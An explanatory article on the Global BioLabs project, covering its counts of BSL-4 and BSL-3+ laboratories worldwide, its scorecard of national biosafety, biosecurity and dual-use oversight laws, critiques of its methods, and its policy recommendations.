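# Global BioLabs: its findings on the growth and oversight of high-containment laboratories

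## The project and the laboratories it tracks

Global BioLabs is a research project that counts the world's highest-containment biological laboratories and examines the laws that govern them. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University have led it since its launch in May 2021. The *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (King's College London, 2023), the project's latest full account, lists 69 such laboratories in operation, under construction or planned across 27 countries, up from 59 in 23 countries two years earlier. Canada was the only one of the 27 with national legislation to oversee peaceful research that could be misused.

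The highest safety class is biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), or maximum containment. Laboratories at this level handle lethal, contagious viruses that have few or no effective treatments, such as those that cause Ebola, Lassa fever and smallpox. The project later added a more loosely defined group, BSL-3+ laboratories, which are one level lower and take extra precautions for risky work.

### The biosafety levels

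A biosafety level is a set of building features, equipment and working rules matched to the hazard of the work. The scale runs from BSL-1, for organisms that do not normally make healthy people ill, up to BSL-4. In the United States, the levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish together. Its editors stress in the foreword that the manual is advice, not regulation, and that its core principle is a risk assessment of each experimental protocol. The international counterpart is the World Health Organization (WHO) *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition*, which WHO describes as a de facto global standard.

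Many hospital and university microbiology laboratories operate at BSL-2, where the building itself provides little of the protection. Staff do much of their work at an open bench in coats and gloves. They use a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure with filtered air, for procedures that might release infectious droplets.

BSL-3 is for agents that can infect people through the lungs, such as the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and plague, and its requirements extend to the building. Two sets of self-closing doors separate the laboratory from the corridor. Fans pull air from the clean side towards the contaminated side, and ducts carry the exhaust outdoors without recirculating it. Staff do not work with these agents on an open bench. The University of Cincinnati's summary of the requirements lists exhaust filters as optional. An ordinary BSL-3 laboratory can therefore rely on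 its ventilation system, which, according to George Washington University's guide, dilutes the laboratory air and discharges it away from the building.

A BSL-4 laboratory occupies a separate building or an isolated zone with its own air supply, exhaust and vacuum lines. The exhaust passes through high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters, which trap almost all fine airborne particles, and a treatment system decontaminates liquid waste. Staff change clothes on the way in and shower on the way out, and they decontaminate all material before it leaves. In most of these laboratories, people work in full-body suits with their own air supply, kept at a higher pressure than the room so air flows out through any tear. The alternative is to keep the pathogen inside a line of connected, sealed cabinets and reach in through fixed gloves. Of the 49 BSL-4 laboratories whose design the Global BioLabs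 team could establish, 41 use suits, seven use cabinets and one uses both.

*The rise of maximum containment laboratories*, a video by English (2023) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, traces these laboratories back to the first major outbreak of Marburg virus in Europe, in 1967. Their staff diagnose suspected infections, study how pathogens behave, and develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. Public health agencies run most of them, Koblentz explained in George Mason University's *A New Interactive Map Reveals Where the Deadliest Germs Are Studied*, although many people picture secret military sites. Military work can also serve public health, as Koblentz illustrated with Ebola. Most research on the virus before 2014 was for biodefence, and scientists then used that research to develop tools against the large outbreak in West Africa.

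BSL-3 laboratories do more routine work. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes a World Bank programme that launched reference laboratories in Ethiopia and Zambia in 2019 to work on tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria.

Containment measures differ between countries and there is no single definition of maximum containment (BSL-4), so the project adopted the WHO manual's criteria. In general these describe a laboratory designed for "Risk Group 4" pathogens, which cause serious disease, spread easily between individuals and usually have no effective treatment or prevention. Popular Science's *Regardless of COVID-19's origins, experts say it's time to tighten up biosecurity* mentions two borderline cases: mobile units and laboratories that could scale up to BSL-4 in a crisis. WHO now ties the containment level less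 closely to the pathogen and asks laboratories to consider the procedure as well. In WHO's example, people run rapid tests for the COVID-19 virus outside any laboratory, but isolating the virus requires much stricter controls.

### BSL-3+

The same reasoning applies to BSL-3+, or "BSL-3 enhanced". Scientists would normally handle the agent at BSL-3, but something about the strain or the procedure raises the risk, though not necessarily enough to warrant BSL-4. The procedure might involve unusually large sample volumes, more concentrated cultures or more aerosol.

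BSL-3+ laboratories usually add precautions such as extra training, better respiratory protection, a change of clothes and a shower on leaving, and more rigorous emergency plans. Their buildings may have HEPA filters on the exhaust, steam sterilisers built into the wall so that waste passes through them on its way out, and systems to decontaminate liquid waste. Access controls and monitoring are usually tighter too. Several of these precautions are standard at BSL-4.

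Scientists working at BSL-3+ most often study highly pathogenic avian influenza, the severe form of bird flu. They have also used these laboratories to study the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, which a team recreated in 2005. Some gain-of-function research, experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, has also taken place at this level. In the best-known of these experiments, in 2011, scientists adapted the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets.

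There is no agreed set of precautions that a laboratory must have to be called BSL-3+. International guidelines define BSL-1 to BSL-4 but not BSL-3+, and the Global BioLabs team found that the required enhancements vary among the documents that recommend it. Existing guidance tends to address one virus at a time. CDC's *Interim Risk Assessment and Biosafety Level Recommendations for Working With Influenza A(H7N9)* adds enhancements to the standard levels for a single strain of bird flu. Universities also write their own rules, such as the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Requirements for H5 Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Research* (2025), a twelve-page document on one group of viruses.

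Such rules can differ from the general list on basic points. The University of South Carolina reproduces the American criteria for H5N1 strains that spread between mammals, which do not require a laboratory to decontaminate water from showers and toilets if its procedures contain the virus at the source. Yet the 2023 report includes systems for decontaminating effluent among the typical enhancements. A laboratory could therefore call itself BSL-3+ whether it treats all its waste water or sends shower water to the sewer.

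In its second inventory, the project located 57 laboratories that describe themselves as BSL-3+. A laboratory doing the same work under the label BSL-3 would not appear.

The label also gives outsiders little assurance. The King's College London team found little to no research on whether the enhancements protect people well enough for the riskier work. In its press release, *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity* (2023), the university made the stronger claim that there is "no evidence" that the measures are adequate. The report's wording is more careful, since a shortage of studies leaves open whether the precautions are too weak, sufficient or excessive.

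Governments do not have to identify BSL-3+ laboratories separately. The annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, have no category for them and cover a state's BSL-4 laboratories, or its BSL-3 laboratories if it has none at BSL-4.

### Biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research

The project sorts the dangers of laboratory work under three headings, which call for different safeguards. *Biosafety* means preventing unintended exposure to a pathogen or release of it. In 2004 a virologist in Beijing caught SARS in an accident at a laboratory below BSL-4, and her mother died of the disease. SARS is not in the highest risk category.

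*Biosecurity* is the prevention of theft, loss, misuse and deliberate release. The standard example is the anthrax letters of 2001, which sickened 17 people in the United States and killed five. *The urgent need for an overhaul of global biorisk management* (Lentzos, Koblentz and Rodgers, 2022) recounts that the Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded the sole perpetrator was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. Airlocks and filters do not protect against a person with legitimate access, so biosecurity rules cover staff vetting and inventories as well as locks.

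*Dual-use research* is done for peaceful purposes but could also help someone cause harm. In 2018 a team led by the virologist David Evans published a paper on how it had built horsepox virus, a close relative of smallpox, from chemically synthesized DNA fragments. An American biotechnology company paid for the work, which cost only $100,000. Evans was unsure whether the project had raised the risk of misuse ("I don't know. Maybe yes") and said the risk had always been there. A laboratory can add to the danger through such an experiment even without a leak or a theft, because publishing the work makes the method available to others.

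Global BioLabs uses *biorisk management*, a concept that WHO endorsed in 2022, as its umbrella term for biosafety, biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research. Gain-of-function research falls under more than one of these headings. Koblentz has compared it to "red teaming", in which people play the adversary to improve their own defences, with nature as the adversary. It may show which animal viruses are close to infecting humans, but it may also produce a pathogen that could escape and a description of how to make it. Lentzos has warned against treating gain-of-function research as the whole problem. In Lentzos's view, regulators learn little from knowing only whether a laboratory does such work, and they need a way to identify high-risk research in general.

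### History and aims

The project launched during a dispute over whether the virus behind COVID-19 had escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which has a BSL-4 laboratory. Popular Science reported at the launch that no biological evidence tied the virus to such a laboratory, and that virologists widely thought a spillover from animals, unrelated to a laboratory, was more likely. The project took no side in the dispute, but Lentzos and Koblentz (2021) argued in *Fifty-nine labs around world handle the deadliest pathogens* that research with dangerous pathogens could start a future pandemic regardless of how COVID-19 began. A year later, they and Joseph Rodgers, a doctoral student on the team, wrote that a credible international investigation into the origin might never take place.

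The project's first products were an interactive map, built with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and a policy brief, *Mapping Maximum Biological Containment Labs Globally*. The project did not yet have its own measure of national oversight, so the brief used the Global Health Security Index, a ranking led by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. It reported that only about a quarter of the countries with BSL-4 laboratories scored high on the index for biosafety and biosecurity.

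From the start, colleagues questioned whether BSL-4 laboratories were where the risks lay. Lentzos agreed with them at the launch webinar, calling those laboratories "the very tip of the iceberg" and a starting point for a wider survey. That survey became the BSL-3+ inventory. By September 2022, the map listed 67 BSL-4 laboratories, and Koblentz was describing BSL-3+ laboratories as increasingly popular for high-risk research (George Mason University, *Continuing to Track the Labs that Handle the Most Dangerous Pathogens*, 2022).

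Earlier that year, the article with Rodgers in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, had called for an international institution with a mandate to register maximum containment laboratories and oversee extremely high-risk research. The report followed in March 2023 (its cover is dated February), with the BSL-3+ inventory and a 48-point scorecard of national laws that the team had designed. On April 27, 2023, Koblentz presented the findings to the oversight subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. In the written statement, *Biosafety and Risky Research*, Koblentz (2023) wrote that the website was meant to document the laboratories, make them more transparent, and educate the public and policy-makers about their oversight.

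That transparency can be used against disinformation. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, the website had over 30,000 visits, compared with a monthly average of nearly 2,000. The project's team presumes that people came because of Russia's unfounded allegations that the United States and its allies were conducting bioweapon activities in Ukrainian public health laboratories. The spike shows demand for information, but not whether the map changed anyone's mind. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Despite risk-management gaps, countries press ahead with new labs that study deadly* (2023) quotes Koblentz in support of the approach: "Accurate information is a prerequisite for an informed debate". In the testimony, Koblentz called transparency the best antidote to disinformation and urged governments to publish the declarations they already make under the Biological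 Weapons Convention.

As of December 2026, the 2023 report is still the latest edition, and its figures describe the world at the beginning of that year. Some of the 18 BSL-4 laboratories then planned or under construction may since have opened, and other projects may have been dropped. The team revised its online map between reports in 2022, so the website may have later entries.

In August 2026, NIH published a draft biosafety policy (NIH, 2026) to replace its guidelines on research with recombinant and synthetic DNA, which contain the American criteria for H5N1. The draft would extend NIH's rules to all biohazards but ease them for low-risk work. The comment period closed on October 19.

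## How many high-containment laboratories there are and where they are being built

There is no comprehensive international register of high-containment laboratories, as Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues pointed out in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026), so the Global BioLabs team compiled its own dataset. It collected names from earlier studies and reports, then checked each institution's website for construction dates, publications, research focus and affiliations. It searched the scientific literature and the internet for missing information, then contacted the laboratories to verify and complete their entries. Finally, it asked an international group of experts to review the dataset. The team later used the same steps for BSL-3+ laboratories.

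This procedure works best for institutions that publish. Zoppè (2022), in *High-level biocontainment laboratories*, argued that laboratories are hard to count precisely because some are hidden by military secrecy or to protect industrial property. One of the article's two peer reviewers did not approve it. Koblentz was more confident in the 2023 testimony to Congress, saying that the existence of BSL-4 facilities is not secret and that nearly every one has a website. Official declarations allow only a partial check, because of the 20 countries that have operating BSL-4 laboratories and file declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, only nine make those declarations public.

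Many entries also have gaps. For the 69 BSL-4 laboratories on its 2023 list, the team could find the owner of 66, the location of 62 and the floor area of only 46, so the percentages below have different denominators.

### BSL-4 laboratories

Global BioLabs counted 59 laboratories in 23 countries in 2021. George Mason University reported that the total had risen to 67 in 26 countries by September 2022, and by the beginning of 2023 it was 69 in 27. Of the 69 laboratories, 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. The table combines Lentzos and Koblentz's 2021 regional figures with those in the 2023 report from King's College London.

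| Region | BSL-4, 2021 | BSL-4, 2023 | Operating in 2023 | Planned or under construction in 2023 | BSL-3+, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 25 | 26 | 24 | 2 | 21 |
| Asia | 13 | 20 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| North America | 14 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 19 |
| Oceania | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Africa | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| South America | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 59 | 69 | 51 | 18 | 57 |

(The third and fourth number columns divide the 2023 BSL-4 total by status.)

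Europe has the most BSL-4 laboratories, but Asia has seven of the ten that the project added between 2021 and 2023, and 11 of the 18 that had yet to open. India planned four, in addition to its existing two. China, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Taiwan planned one each. If all 11 open, Asia will have more than twice as many operating laboratories as in 2023, though still fewer than Europe. Outside Asia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Côte d'Ivoire were each building one laboratory, and Brazil, Canada, Spain and the United States each planned one.

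Three-quarters of BSL-4 laboratories began operating after 2000, and the team describes two building booms. Koblentz attributed the first to the anthrax letters of 2001 and the SARS outbreak of 2003. COVID-19 prompted the second. Between the start of the pandemic and the beginning of 2023, nine countries announced plans for 12 laboratories, and five of those countries would be building their first.

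Growth over a longer period is hard to measure. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites data from 2010 and 2011 that put the world total at 38, with 14 in Europe and ten in the United States. An increase from 38 to 51 operating laboratories would mean gradual growth of about one a year. However, George Mason University reported in 2021 that at least 20 laboratories had been built in the previous decade, so no more than about 31 of the 51 could date from before then. The older list is a poor baseline because it probably included laboratories that had not yet opened, have since closed or do not meet the project's criteria.

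Of the 66 BSL-4 laboratories with a known owner, 41 are government-owned public health institutions, 13 are primarily defence laboratories, ten belong to universities and two are private. Of the 65 whose research the team could classify, 54 focus only on human health, seven only on animal disease and four on both. Fifteen laboratories have the special facilities for infected animals, eight of them in the United States. Two, one in Australia and one in the United States, can work with infected ticks and other arthropods.

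BSL-4 laboratories also tend to be small. Of the 46 with a known floor area, 22 have less than 200 square metres, roughly the size of a singles tennis court, and only nine have more than 1,000. The Wuhan Institute of Virology was the largest in 2021, with 3,000 square metres, but the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Kansas was due to overtake it with over 4,000. Koblentz told George Mason University that even a laboratory under 200 square metres may have to fit in chemical showers, animal rooms and sterilisers, as well as the "hot zone" where staff handle the live agent. The BSL-4 area can be a tiny part of a large site. Zoppè gives the example of the Australian laboratory in Geelong, which has 15,000 square metres of laboratory space, of which 100 are BSL-4, along with two BSL-4 animal rooms.

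Of the 62 laboratories with a known location, 46 (74%) are or will be in urban areas. The project counts a site as urban if more than 50,000 people live within 2.5 miles (4 km) of it, an average of about 1,000 people per square kilometre, so the category includes medium-sized towns as well as capitals. The report's executive summary says that about 75% of "existing operational" laboratories are urban, but the 46 include planned ones. The team is concerned that a dense population could make an accidental release worse. An urban site may also have practical advantages, because many of these laboratories serve public health and some are inside hospitals.

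### How much of the growth consists of plans

The project's total includes planned laboratories, so it rises when a new laboratory is announced or when the team finds an older one it had missed, but not when a planned laboratory opens. The rise from 59 to 69 therefore does not show how many laboratories opened.

Lentzos and Koblentz gave only a combined total for 2021, not the number of laboratories already operating, so their figures don't show how many opened in those two years. Later figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the additions were plans. In a 2022 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, written with Rodgers, they put the total at around 60. They knew of four laboratories outside Russia announced since the pandemic began, one each in India, the Philippines, Taiwan and the United States. By the beginning of 2023, the total had risen by about nine, to 69, and the number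 of such announcements had risen by eight, to 12, so most of the increase was probably plans. The article also notes that a BSL-4 laboratory takes several years to design, build and commission, so a project first announced after the 2021 count could hardly have been operating by early 2023.

Counts of planned laboratories can change quickly. The 2022 article listed 19 newly announced laboratories in five countries, 15 of them in Russia. The 2023 report listed 12 in nine countries and none in Russia. The project's main total cannot have included most of the Russian plans, since adding 15 to the original 59 would have given 74. It is unclear why the Russian plans disappeared from the list. Russia may have dropped them, or the team may have found that the buildings would not meet its definition of BSL-4. The 2022 article also reported that China intended to build up to five more laboratories,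 but the 2023 list includes at most one there.

The exclusion of 15 planned Russian laboratories matters for the project's finding that most new construction is in Asia. If they were included, Russia alone would have had more planned laboratories than the 11 in the rest of Asia.

A planned BSL-4 laboratory may never be built. According to Zoppè, such a facility can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build and easily $10 million a year to run, and planners often fail to anticipate the running costs. In 2013, *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* called the long-term sustainability of existing facilities the most urgent issue. It also reported at least four more laboratories in planning or under construction in the Netherlands, Italy and Germany. Ten years later, the Netherlands was not among the 27 countries on the Global BioLabs list, which includes planned laboratories.

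The Canadian plan on the 2023 list is probably the Saskatoon project of the Vaccine and Infectious Disease Organization (VIDO). VIDO's *Containment Level 4 in Saskatoon* (2026) explains to the public what Containment Level 4 (equivalent to BSL-4) means, why Canada needs this research capacity and how such facilities operate safely.

### BSL-3+ laboratories

Global BioLabs mapped 57 BSL-3+ laboratories in 28 countries, and 40 of the laboratories are in Europe or North America. The laboratories chose the BSL-3+ label themselves, so the map may partly reflect where the label is popular.

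Universities run 25 of the 57 BSL-3+ laboratories, a much larger share than at BSL-4. Government public health bodies run another 25, four are private, and three are defence laboratories. Animal disease is also more prominent than at BSL-4, with 13 laboratories working only on animal health and another 12 on both animal and human health, which fits the importance of bird flu in BSL-3+ research. Of the 57, 46 (81%) are in urban areas, by the same definition as before.

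Only two of these laboratories had yet to open, one under construction in the United States and one planned in Brazil. The number of BSL-3+ laboratories may still be growing, though. An existing BSL-3 laboratory can add precautions and adopt the label without a new building, so there may be no construction project for the team to find.

Together, the two lists contain 126 laboratories, of which 106 were operating. The United States had 28 of the operating laboratories and was developing three more. Europe had 45, or 42%, according to the project's own figures, although Koblentz told Congress that it was home to half of the world's BSL-4 and BSL-3+ laboratories.

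### Other counts

Other counts of BSL-4 laboratories range from well below the project's figure to well above it. A review by Garbuglia and colleagues cites a WHO figure of 43 and a count of 110 in 34 countries, which comes from a mapping study by Muluneh, Moa and colleagues (2025) in the *Journal of Public Health*.

Such gaps may arise partly because some counts include unfinished laboratories and others don't. Garbuglia and colleagues cite three counts of BSL-4 laboratories in the United States from 2007 and 2008, which gave totals of 12, 11 and, from the Government Accountability Office, five. The 12 included three under construction and two of unconfirmed status, and the 11 included four under construction. Without those, both counts fall to seven, much closer to five. This distinction is easily lost when people quote a total, as when the review describes the project's 69 laboratories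 as operational or under construction, although 15 were only planned.

Counting the self-contained laboratories within each facility, rather than the facilities themselves, could change the total even more. The eight approved BSL-4 facilities in the European Union in 2013 contained at least 20 separate subunits, according to *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe*. Zoppè observed that many of the facilities on the Global BioLabs list include two or more independent units.

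Definitions and sources also differ. A count might include borderline cases such as mobile units. Garbuglia and colleagues mention a BSL-4 laboratory that Kyrgyzstan established with Canadian support, but Kyrgyzstan is not among the project's 27 countries. The newer count may also include laboratories that nobody had announced by early 2023, though at the project's rate of about five additions a year, these would explain only a small part of the difference.

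Muluneh and colleagues placed 46% of their 110 laboratories, or about 51, in WHO's European Region, which includes Russia and Central Asia. The project's list has about 27 there, counting Kazakhstan. More than half of the 41-laboratory gap between the lists is therefore in that region. Counting subunits could explain all of the regional gap, and including the 15 Russian plans could explain most of it. Neither would explain why Muluneh and colleagues found BSL-4 laboratories in seven more countries than the project did. That part of the gap must come from different definitions, different sources or new projects. Someone would have to match the two lists laboratory by laboratory to find out how much each factor contributes and which list is more accurate.

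Estimates for ordinary BSL-3 laboratories agree more closely on the number of laboratories than on the number of countries that have them. Muluneh and colleagues found 3,515 laboratories in 149 countries, while Zoppè cites an estimate of over 3,000 in only 86 countries. Muluneh and colleagues place 47.1% of their total, or about 1,650 laboratories, in the United States. That figure is plausible, since *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives a US total of 1,362 for 2008.

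In 2022, CSET instead searched English-language papers published between 2006 and 2021 for institutions that had done BSL-3 work. *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness* reports that the search found such institutions in 57 countries, only eight of which had more than ten. The method misses laboratories that diagnose disease and rarely publish, such as the tuberculosis reference laboratories that the United States helped establish in Kyrgyzstan and Zambia. The count is therefore a minimum, and it is skewed towards countries where scientists publish a lot.

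CSET's count of countries and the project's count of BSL-3+ laboratories are, by coincidence, both 57. *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases*, a 2025 modelling paper that uses the project's data, mistakes CSET's 57 for the number of BSL-3 locations in the world and calls its closeness to the BSL-3+ count "somewhat suspicious". The world total must be higher than 57, because eight countries have more than ten institutions each, which makes at least 88. The project's 57 laboratories are equal to less than 2% of the BSL-3 laboratories that Muluneh and colleagues found. Nobody has established how many other BSL-3 laboratories do similar work without using the BSL-3+ label.

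## How countries score on laboratory oversight, and what the authors recommend

The Global BioLabs team also checked which national laws laboratories must obey in each of the 27 countries with a BSL-4 laboratory or plans for one. It turned the answers into a scorecard, which King's College London published in the 2023 report. The scorecard has 41 metrics worth 48 points, of which 20 are for biosafety, 18 for biosecurity and 10 for the oversight of dual-use research.

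### How the scorecard works

Most metrics are yes-or-no questions worth one point. A country earns a point, for example, if its rules require laboratories to train staff, decontaminate waste or report incidents. The team drew the questions from six international frameworks, including ISO 35001, a 2019 standard for managing biological risks in laboratories. It added a few of its own, such as whether the law protects whistleblowers. Countries earn points only for statutory measures such as laws, regulations and rules, not for guidance or voluntary guidelines.

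National legislation and national oversight account for most of the points in the dual-use part. Legislation is worth four points. An agency with national responsibility for oversight is worth three, or two if the only review comes from research funders. Awareness-raising, whistleblower protection and self-regulation by scientists are worth one each.

| Part of the scorecard | Maximum points | Countries scoring high | Medium | Low |
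|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | 20 | 21 | 2 | 4 |
| Biosecurity | 18 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Dual-use research | 10 | 1 | 2 | 24 |
| Overall | 48 | 7 | 15 | 5 |

Laws to prevent accidents are the most common. Of the 27 countries, 22 have rules on engineering controls, occupational health and the safe transport of pathogens. Ten have no biosafety rule requiring laboratories to keep an inventory, and a laboratory without an inventory may not notice that a vial is missing. On biosecurity, 24 countries control exports, but only 12 require a security risk assessment and 11 require protection for information and computer systems. Only two get the point for screening DNA orders, which means checking customers and searching the orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens.

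Few countries oversee dual-use research. Only Canada has national legislation on it. Taiwan has an agency responsible for it but no law, and Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States rely on research funders. The other 22 countries have no oversight system, and nine of them score zero on this part. Countries without BSL-4 laboratories seem to do no better. Garbuglia and colleagues cite Muluneh and colleagues' finding that 91.6% of countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory lack even guidelines for dual-use research of concern.

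Canada leads the table with 46 points, and the United States comes second with 42. The United States earns all 18 points for biosecurity and 19 for biosafety, where it loses one because it lacks a national biosafety oversight body. It earns five dual-use points, two for review by funders and one each for awareness-raising, whistleblower protection and self-regulation.

China scores 18 points for biosafety and 15 for biosecurity, because its rules cover every practical measure on the list except DNA screening. It scores zero for dual-use research. Its total of 33 puts it at the top of the medium group.

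### Weaknesses in the design

A country can score high overall with almost no dual-use oversight. France is rated high with 38 out of 48 points, only one of them for dual-use research. Even a country with no dual-use points could score 36, which would count as high, since Taiwan's 35 does. The other two parts are worth 38 points together, but whistleblower protection earns a point in each of the three parts, so a country without it loses a point in those two as well.

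That one point is for whistleblower protection. A law qualifies if it could apply to laboratory staff, even if it doesn't mention laboratories. Six countries, including France, India and Sweden, get their only dual-use point from such protections. The same protection is counted three times, which can change a country's rating. A whistleblower law would raise China's score from 33 to 36, and its rating from medium to high, even if nothing changed in its laboratories.

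The rule that only statutory measures count has exceptions. Eight of the 48 points are for biosafety associations, participation in treaties and international groups, or self-regulation by scientists. These points make up nearly all of the lowest scores. Saudi Arabia, Gabon and Côte d'Ivoire have 12 points between them, and only one, Gabon's point for occupational health, is for a specific national rule.

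The US point for DNA screening is doubtful for a similar reason. Only France and the United States receive this point, and the report does not name the American law behind it. The best-known US measure at the time was voluntary guidance for DNA suppliers, which the Department of Health and Human Services first issued in 2010. Without a binding rule, the US total should be 41, which would still rank second, and France would be the only one of the 27 countries with a screening requirement.

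Koblentz told Congress that the scores do not measure how rigorously a country applies its laws or whether laboratories comply, and that they leave out regional rules and any stricter practices within a laboratory. The lack of data on enforcement and compliance matters even for the United States, which scores near the top of the table. Between 2017 and early 2022, NIH reportedly funded at least eight projects that appeared to involve gain-of-function research, but sent only three to the health department for the special review that US policy required.

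The scorecard also cannot show whether oversight has improved since 2021, when the project still relied on the Global Health Security Index. Biosafety results were much better in 2023 because the measure changed, not because many countries passed new laws. In 2021, Lentzos and Koblentz counted three countries with national policies for overseeing dual-use research (Australia, Canada and the United States), while the 2023 report counts only one with legislation. Australia and the United States probably dropped out because a policy was no longer enough.

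Later publications have added to the confusion. RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025) presents the 2021 results as if they were current, and Garbuglia and colleagues give Australia and Canada 18 points for biosafety, although both have the full 20.

The project has little support for one of its main messages, that the building boom has so far not led to stronger oversight, because data from a single point in time cannot show whether oversight got stronger. In King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens*, Lentzos made the more defensible claim that the boom has not come with "sufficient" oversight.

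### Governance and stability

The scorecard does not cover enforcement, so the team built two indexes as a rough guide to whether a country can enforce its laws. The Governance index combines Transparency International, Freedom House and World Bank ratings of matters such as corruption and political freedom. The Stability index draws on five sources on conflict, terrorism, state repression and related problems.

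These sources use different scales, so the team converted each rating into a percentile, (M + 0.5R) / Y × 100, where M is the number of countries ranked below the country being scored, R is the number at the same rank (including that country) and Y is the total. In a list of 27 with no ties, the middle country has 13 below it and scores (13 + 0.5) / 27 × 100 = 50. A country's score on each index is the average of its percentiles.

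The scores compare the 27 countries only with one another, so roughly half will fall below 50 however well governed they are. The US Stability score of 35 means that it ranks low in this group, not that it is unstable by world standards.

The table shows the 14 countries that were planning or building BSL-4 laboratories at the beginning of 2023.

| Country | BSL-4 laboratories planned or under construction | Biosafety (20) | Biosecurity (18) | Dual-use (10) | Total (48) | Governance | Stability |
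|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1 | 20 | 17 | 9 | 46 | 86 | 66 |
| United States | 2 | 19 | 18 | 5 | 42 | 60 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 18 | 17 | 5 | 40 | 76 | 63 |
| Japan | 1 | 19 | 17 | 2 | 38 | 74 | 79 |
| Taiwan | 1 | 18 | 14 | 3 | 35 | 71 | 75 |
| China | 1 | 18 | 15 | 0 | 33 | 25 | 26 |
| Singapore | 1 | 18 | 13 | 0 | 31 | 77 | 79 |
| Spain | 1 | 18 | 13 | 0 | 31 | 56 | 58 |
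| Kazakhstan | 1 | 16 | 13 | 1 | 30 | 22 | 42 |
| Brazil | 1 | 18 | 9 | 1 | 28 | 26 | 23 |
| India | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 30 | 15 |
| Philippines | 1 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 10 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 16 | 18 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 29 | 25 |

Ten of the 18 unfinished laboratories (56%) are in countries that score below 50 on Governance, compared with 12 of the 51 operating ones (24%). Four of the ten are in India. Without India the shares would be 43% and 20%, so India alone does not explain the contrast. Twelve of the 18 are in countries that score below 50 on Stability, but two of those 12 are in the United States.

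India, the Philippines, Côte d'Ivoire and Saudi Arabia raise the greatest concern, as they have few of the relevant laws and score low on both indexes. Together they were planning or building seven of the 18 laboratories. Koblentz pointed out in 2023 that countries in this position still had time to improve their laws before the laboratories opened.

The average of the two indexes correlates with the scorecard at 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and statistically accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores. Well-governed, stable countries tend to have more of the laws, though part of the correlation may arise because both the Stability index and the scorecard's questions draw on the Global Health Security Index.

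Brazil, China, Kazakhstan, Russia and the United States are the five countries that earn more than half the scorecard's points but average below 50 on the two indexes. Russia has 27 points but a Governance score of only nine, so its laws may be a poor guide to what happens in its laboratories.

### The recommendations and what became of them

Laboratories could act soonest on the recommendation to adopt ISO 35001, which Koblentz called "low-hanging fruit". The standard requires a laboratory to keep a register of risks and incidents, review all its procedures before bringing in a new pathogen, and follow up small warning signs such as repeated equipment faults. It also covers threats from the laboratory's own staff, but it does not specify physical features such as walls or filters. Outside auditors can check the resulting records.

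In 2021, no BSL-4 laboratory had signed up to the standard. Garbuglia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that its use was still limited and that there was no single international scheme for certifying BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. They suggested an independent international auditing body. Lentzos and Koblentz had proposed giving that job to the existing International Experts Group of Biosafety and Biosecurity Regulators, whose members come from 11 countries. Under this plan, regulators would review one another's laboratories, as already happens in nuclear safety.

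The authors want WHO to write evidence-based criteria for BSL-3+ laboratories. States could then change the annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention to include these laboratories. The criteria need to come first because states cannot consistently declare a category that nobody has defined. The authors also want the declaration forms to cover whether each laboratory follows ISO 35001 and how the country oversees dual-use research, and they want every state to publish its declarations. Between 2017 and 2021, only 35–40% of the states that filed declarations made them public.

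The authors also ask WHO for guidance on protecting researchers who collect samples from wild animals. To help countries with less experience, they want every WHO region to have a centre for biorisk management. In 2023, the four existing centres were in Canada, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States, which left the Western Pacific, the Eastern Mediterranean, Africa and Southeast Asia without one.

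The report called on the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, to pass a resolution on laboratory biological risk management. The Assembly adopted one in 2024, and WHO published updated guidance on laboratory biosecurity the same year. The Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in 2025, gives laboratory risk management far less attention. According to RAND, the agreement mentions it only twice.

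Lentzos and Koblentz expected global agreements to be slow, so they also proposed a "minilateral" approach, in which a small group of willing countries acts first and others join later. Existing groups could carry out much of this plan. The Global Health Security Agenda, which has more than 70 member countries, could help pay for laboratories in poorer countries to adopt ISO 35001, and networks of high-containment laboratories could try out the standard.

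The authors concede that this approach sacrifices inclusiveness, and the countries with the weakest laws could stay outside. But some of those countries do take part in international efforts. India scores ten out of 14 on a separate measure of international engagement, but 11 out of 48 on the main scorecard. Saudi Arabia scores nine and three on the same measures. Both countries seem to have difficulty turning international commitments into national law.

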